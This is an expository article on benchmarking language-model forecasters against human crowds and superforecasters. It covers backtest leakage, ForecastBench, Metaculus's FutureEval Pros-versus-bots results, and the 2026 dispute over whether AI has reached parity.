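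- **Combining forecasts.** Each version made three forecasts, and the system took a trimmed mean, an average that gives less influence to extreme values.

To create the fine-tuning data, the researchers generated 73,632 pieces of reasoning on older questions and kept those whose forecasts beat the crowd's. This filter alone might have rewarded lucky, overconfident guesses, so they also discarded any whose forecasts were more than 15 percentage points from the crowd's. They then trained the model on 6,000 of the 13,253 pieces that remained.

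| Forecaster | Brier score | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human crowd | 0.149 | 77.0% |
| Full system | 0.179 | 71.5% |
| System without fine-tuning | 0.186 | 70.6% |
| System without fine-tuning or news | 0.206 | 66.6% |
| GPT-4 with a simple prompt, no news | 0.208 | – |
| Always 50% | 0.250 | – |

The full system closed about half of the gap between GPT-4 alone and the crowd. Most of the improvement came from news, as in Autocast++, and a smaller part came from fine-tuning. These results are for 2023 models. By 2026, bots were close to the crowd's accuracy on Metaculus, according to the platform's review *AI forecasting in 2026*.

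The system's main weakness was hedging. It rarely gave very low probabilities, even when the crowd was almost sure that something would not happen, so the crowd's lead over it grew as the evidence became decisive. Halawi and colleagues suspected that safety training had caused this hedging.

They also looked for conditions in which the system could beat the crowd. Using a separate set of questions, they chose three: the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, the forecast date was one of the first three, and the system had found at least five relevant articles. On the test questions, 22% of forecasts met all three conditions. For these forecasts, the system's Brier score was 0.240 and the crowd's was 0.247.

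This is a narrow win on questions where neither did much better than always saying 50%. The first condition makes a poor crowd score likely, because even perfectly calibrated forecasts between 30% and 70% have an expected Brier score of 0.21 to 0.25. Halawi and colleagues call the result significant because the difference was more than 1.5 standard errors, but researchers usually require about two. They also acknowledge that their standard errors are probably too small, because the calculation treats repeated forecasts on the same question as independent.

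Adding the system's forecasts to the crowd's helped slightly. An average that gave the crowd four times as much weight as the system scored 0.146 on the full test set, compared with 0.149 for the crowd alone.

### Why the crowd's accuracy fell

The crowd's accuracy was 77.0% in this test and 92.4% in Autocast. Halawi and colleagues took this as a sign that their questions were harder. But they also scored crowd forecasts made much earlier, when less was known, which would lower the crowd's accuracy even on identical questions.

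The choice of platforms clearly mattered. The crowd was right 86.6% of the time on Metaculus but only 67.9% on Manifold, and about two thirds of the test questions came from Manifold and Polymarket, which Autocast did not use. On the three platforms that both tests used, the crowd averaged about 84.5%, weighted by the number of questions, so the choice of platforms could explain about half of the 15-point drop.

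Timing mattered too. The crowd's accuracy was 74.4% on the first three dates. Halawi and colleagues write that these dates supplied 66% of the forecasts, which implies an accuracy of roughly 82% on the last two. But the questions also changed, because those that resolved early had dropped out by the later dates. Researchers could test the effect of timing more cleanly with Autocast's daily crowd forecasts, by scoring the crowd on the same 390 yes/no questions a week, a month and three months before closing.

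## From replayed questions to live ones, and the gap in 2026

Halawi and colleagues used only questions that opened after their models' stated cutoffs, but some answers could still leak in the same way as the one about Queen Elizabeth's 100th birthday. Their test questions had all resolved by January 2024, but some had much later deadlines. Paleka and colleagues give the example "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", which could have resolved by then only as "Yes". They estimate that at least 3.8% of the dataset needed no forecasting for this reason. The effect on the results was probably small. If the system had scored perfectly on 3.8% of the questions instead of getting its average Brier score, its overall score would have improved by about 0.007, less than a quarter of the 0.030 by which it trailed the crowd. In a later dataset from another group, the share was at least 10%.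 A safer backtest includes only questions that could have resolved either way by the time of the test.

News searches can also leak outcomes, even when limited by date. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won the 2024 Nobel Peace Prize, and asked for pages from January to September 2024. One result carried a January date but mentioned the prize, which the Nobel committee announced in October. Websites often update a page without changing its date, or show new headlines beside an old article. Removing pages that reveal the outcome doesn't fully solve this, because the original version of a page may have pointed to the wrong answer. Removing it then helps the model avoid a mistake that a real forecaster might have made.

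Companies publish knowledge cutoffs to warn users about outdated answers, and they don't guarantee that a model knows nothing later. A cutoff may cover only the main training text, and user feedback collected afterwards can add a little newer information. Paleka and colleagues suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the cutoff, or using only events from after the model's release.

Researchers often check for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions from before and after its training cutoff. Zhang and Stadie showed that this check can indicate leakage where there is none. They tested five leading models on questions that had resolved at least 30 days after each model's cutoff, so the answers could not have been in the training data. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions, which auditors take as a sign of leakage. The models did better because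 their training data was legitimately more informative about the period just after the cutoff than about later months. To distinguish this advantage from leakage, researchers can look for a sudden jump in errors exactly at the cutoff, or compare the model with another whose training ended before the events.

A model can also copy human forecasts. For example, people have been betting on the prediction market Manifold since May 2023 on whether AI would win at least a bronze medal at the International Math Olympiad by the end of 2025. A model that remembers or finds those odds can match the crowd without forecasting anything itself. Asking about events that haven't happened yet prevents the other kinds of leakage, but it doesn't stop a model from copying human forecasts.

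### The first live tests

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a Metaculus tournament that ran from July to October 2023 and had 843 participants. They gave it each question's background and resolution criteria, told it to act as a superforecaster, and compared its single forecast with the crowd's on the same day. On the 23 yes/no questions, GPT-4's Brier score was 0.20 and the crowd's was 0.07. GPT-4's forecast was on the correct side of 50% for 16 questions, and the crowd's was for 22. This 26-percentage-point gap in accuracy is almost the same as Autocast's, although here the crowd did not have the advantage of a last-minute forecast.

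GPT-4's score was not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But with so few questions, the margin of error was about 0.08, so GPT-4 may have had some skill that the test was too small to detect.

A small test can also make a model look as good as people. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (2024), Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues combined the forecasts of twelve language models on 31 yes/no questions and found no significant difference in accuracy from a crowd of 925 people. But if scores varied as much from question to question as in the 2023 tournament, the margin of error on the difference was about 0.07. The models could then have trailed the crowd by twice as much as Halawi and colleagues' system did without the test detecting it. Showing that models and people are nearly equal requires a margin smaller than any difference researchers care about. By the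 same calculation, a margin of 0.01 would take about 1,500 questions, or fewer if the models and people tended to do badly on the same ones.

### How the standing benchmarks work

Two benchmarks now supply new questions continually. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the first, which Karger, Bastani and colleagues introduced in *ForecastBench* (2024). *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) describes the current rules. Each round has 500 questions, half of which are market questions from Manifold, Polymarket, Metaculus and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. A program generates the other half, called dataset questions, from regularly updated sources such as share prices, economic statistics and counts of armed conflicts.

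Entrants answer different questions at different times, so ForecastBench adjusts for difficulty. On a market question, it subtracts the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If an event happens after the market gave it 60% and a forecaster gave it 70%, the forecaster's adjusted score is 0.09 − 0.16 = −0.07, and a negative score means the forecaster beat the market. ForecastBench then converts the average into an index on which higher is better:

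Index = 100 × [1 − √(adjusted score + average market error)]

The superforecasters' adjusted score on market questions is −0.0173. In August 2026 the average market error was 0.0769, which gave them an index of 75.6. The same forecasts had an index of 80.3 in April because the average market error was lower then, so index scores from different dates are not comparable.

The human comparison comes from 39 superforecasters who answered one set of questions in July 2024. Karger and colleagues found them clearly more accurate than the best language model at the time. The top models had all received the crowd forecasts on market questions, and the best model without those forecasts did worse.

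The other benchmark, Metaculus's *FutureEval*, ranks models that all use the same prompt and holds tournaments for bots, which are forecasting programs that outside developers build around such models. A team of ten Pros answers some of the tournament questions. In spring 2025, bots had two hours for each of 348 questions, and Pros had two days for a random sample of 96. Metaculus hid the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying, but the Pros could see and discuss each other's.

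Metaculus selects the ten best bots using only the questions that the Pros did not answer. This prevents bots from making the team through lucky guesses on the questions used for the comparison. It then combines each team's forecasts, usually by taking the median, and calculates a head-to-head score. For a yes/no question, this depends on the probability each team gave to what actually happened:

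Head-to-head score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / Pros' probability)

A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the Pros gave the actual outcome a probability of 60% and the bots gave it 49%, the score is about −20.

### The dispute over parity

The claim that AI has caught up with superforecasters comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks questions into parts, searches for news and combines forecasts from several models, much as Halawi and colleagues' system did. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. On a provisional leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

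A test of whether Cassi's overall score differed from the superforecasters' gave a p-value of 0.41. Entries from xAI and Google DeepMind had p-values between 0.14 and 0.16. These tests found no significant difference, but that doesn't show there is none. Still, the result came early. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that, in a survey the institute published that February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human baseline by 2028, and the median expert expected it by 2030.

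Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, disputed the finding a week later in *Not So Fast*. It objected that the human forecasts were two years old, and that the superforecasters had worked largely alone and made few updates. Superforecasters normally discuss questions and revise their forecasts as news arrives. The comparison does use the median of their forecasts, which provides some of the benefit of a crowd, but not the discussion.

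Good Judgment also doubts that the market questions test judgment about unusual events. One was whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which a model can estimate from climate data. The company's other main objection is that models can copy the market price, which forecasters see with each question. An earlier analysis by the institute found that forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices.

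Dominus tested whether entrants added anything to the market prices. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for the number of tests. This comparison is a little harsh because it uses the price on the day forecasts were due, while entrants were shown a price ten days older. But even submitting that older price would give an index of 70.9, which Dominus calls the copier line, and 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no higher.

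Copying the displayed price can't explain Cassi's score of 76.6, and copying the newer price would have scored only 72.3. The superforecasters, who scored 75.6, had also seen the prices, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." Copying explains the results of ordinary models much better. ForecastBench's own test models typically scored 68.1 on market questions with prices but 51.5 without them, barely better than always answering 50%.

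The age of the human baseline is a more serious problem. The superforecasters' market score comes from only 57 questions, all from 2024, while AI systems have answered as many as 3,076 others. Dominus adjusted for how uncertain the market had been about each group of questions, and the superforecasters' result barely changed. But nobody can tell from these data whether beating the market was equally hard in 2024 and 2026. The superforecasters' lead over the market could plausibly be from 0.002 to 0.035 in Brier score, and Cassi's from 0.006 to 0.040, so either could be well ahead of the other.

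The institute acknowledged much of this in its announcement. It listed the old baseline as a caveat, said the results were more consistent with parity than with an AI lead, and planned a new superforecaster round for fall 2026. When Dominus asked about the scoring, the institute said that tournament entrants have tools, so the newer market price is the right standard for them. Good Judgment argues that repeating the same design would not fix the underlying problem, and wants a contest with continual updates and questions from real decision-makers.

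### Pros against bots

FutureEval avoids relying on an old baseline because Pros and bots answer the same new questions each season. In July, Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every contest "by a large margin". That finding did not hold for the latest tournament, whose results Metaculus published in September.

| Season | Bots' head-to-head score | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
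| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −7 to 6 |

The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1. The difference between the teams was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), and that p-value implies the approximate interval in the table. On yes/no questions, an average score of −0.26 would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome 99.7% as much probability as the Pros did. At the ends of the interval, they would have given it about 7% less or 6% more. The summer result is much stronger evidence of near-equality than the 31-question test in 2024, though it doesn't rule out a small lead for either side.

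Bots did worse in the first half of 2025, partly because Metaculus had added numerical and multiple-choice questions. In Q2 2025, the bot team scored −32.9 on multiple-choice questions and −14.8 on yes/no questions. Metaculus suspects that the Pros also improved as they learned to work together.

By spring 2026 the bots were slightly ahead on numerical questions. Metaculus also entered simple bots of its own, and for the first time none finished in the top ten. This suggests that the extra research and forecasting steps in the developers' systems had become more important since 2025, when Metaculus concluded that the choice of model mattered most.

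The best individual Pros are still ahead of the best individual bots. In summer 2026, Wilson found that Pros took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring. Combining bots helps only if they are good; a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The questions resolve within a few months, so we can infer little from these results about longer-range forecasting.

On August 20, 2026, bots held five of the top ten places in the public Metaculus summer cup, including first, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, but now thinks they are close.

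### Replay with better archives

Live tests are slow, and researchers can't repeat an old test on a new model under the same conditions. So in fall 2026, two groups returned to backtesting with dated news, as in Autocast. Their models are agents that choose their own searches and read whole articles, whereas Autocast's best model received ten shortened articles.

*Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds an archive of 18.8 million articles from Common Crawl and combines it with 1,568 resolved events from Polymarket. An agent forecasts each event on several dates, usually at least three, and can search only articles dated up to the date of the forecast. The last forecast comes at least two days before the market closes, a buffer that Autocast didn't have. *Forecast-Dojo* also compares each forecast with that day's market price, which the agent can't see.

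The article dates are still a weak point. For 59% of the articles, Ye and colleagues used the publication date, although a website may have changed the text after that date and before Common Crawl saved it. A language model also checked the articles found for each event and rejected the event if they seemed to reveal its outcome.

All 12 models did better with research tools, but none matched the market. The best model Brier score was 0.546 on a scale from 0 to 2, compared with 0.498 for the market. The highest model accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 64.5% for the market. Most events had more than two possible outcomes, so these accuracies can't be compared with Autocast's yes/no results. The choice of events may have affected the gap. Ye and colleagues dropped events on which market prices had strongly favored the correct answer throughout, which makes the market look worse, but they also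 gave preference to events on which the price had moved towards the correct answer, which makes it look better.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduced FABench, which dates news more strictly. It has 287 yes/no questions, all asked as of July 1, 2026, and an archive of 20.1 million news pages that Common Crawl had saved before that day, so the pages can't contain later edits. The search ranking also uses only the archive, so later events can't push a page up the results. For background, agents can read old versions of Wikipedia articles.

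Agents can also search the live web, but another language model first checks whether each page's text was public before July 1, and it withheld 16% of pages. This model is not given the question or the answer, so it can't favor evidence that points to the right outcome. When Wang and colleagues repeated the check more thoroughly on 3,087 pages, they found 14 that had passed but seemed to contain later information. The archive alone produced about four fifths of the improvement from research, so leaks through the web search can't explain most of it.

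Agents that could search the open web wrote some of the questions after the outcomes were visible, so hindsight may have influenced which questions they chose. The models' training cutoffs are also a concern. Claude Opus 5.5, whose training data ended in June 2026, was the most accurate model without research tools. It may have remembered something about the outcomes or had more recent background knowledge, and Zhang and Stadie's work shows that we can't tell which from its score alone.

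Wang and colleagues compared the agents with market prices on the 54 questions that matched a Polymarket contract. Six of the eight agents scored close to the market, and the best three scored slightly above it. The agents used newer models than those in Forecast-Dojo and could search the web, which may explain why they did better, but 54 questions are too few to show that they had caught up with the market.
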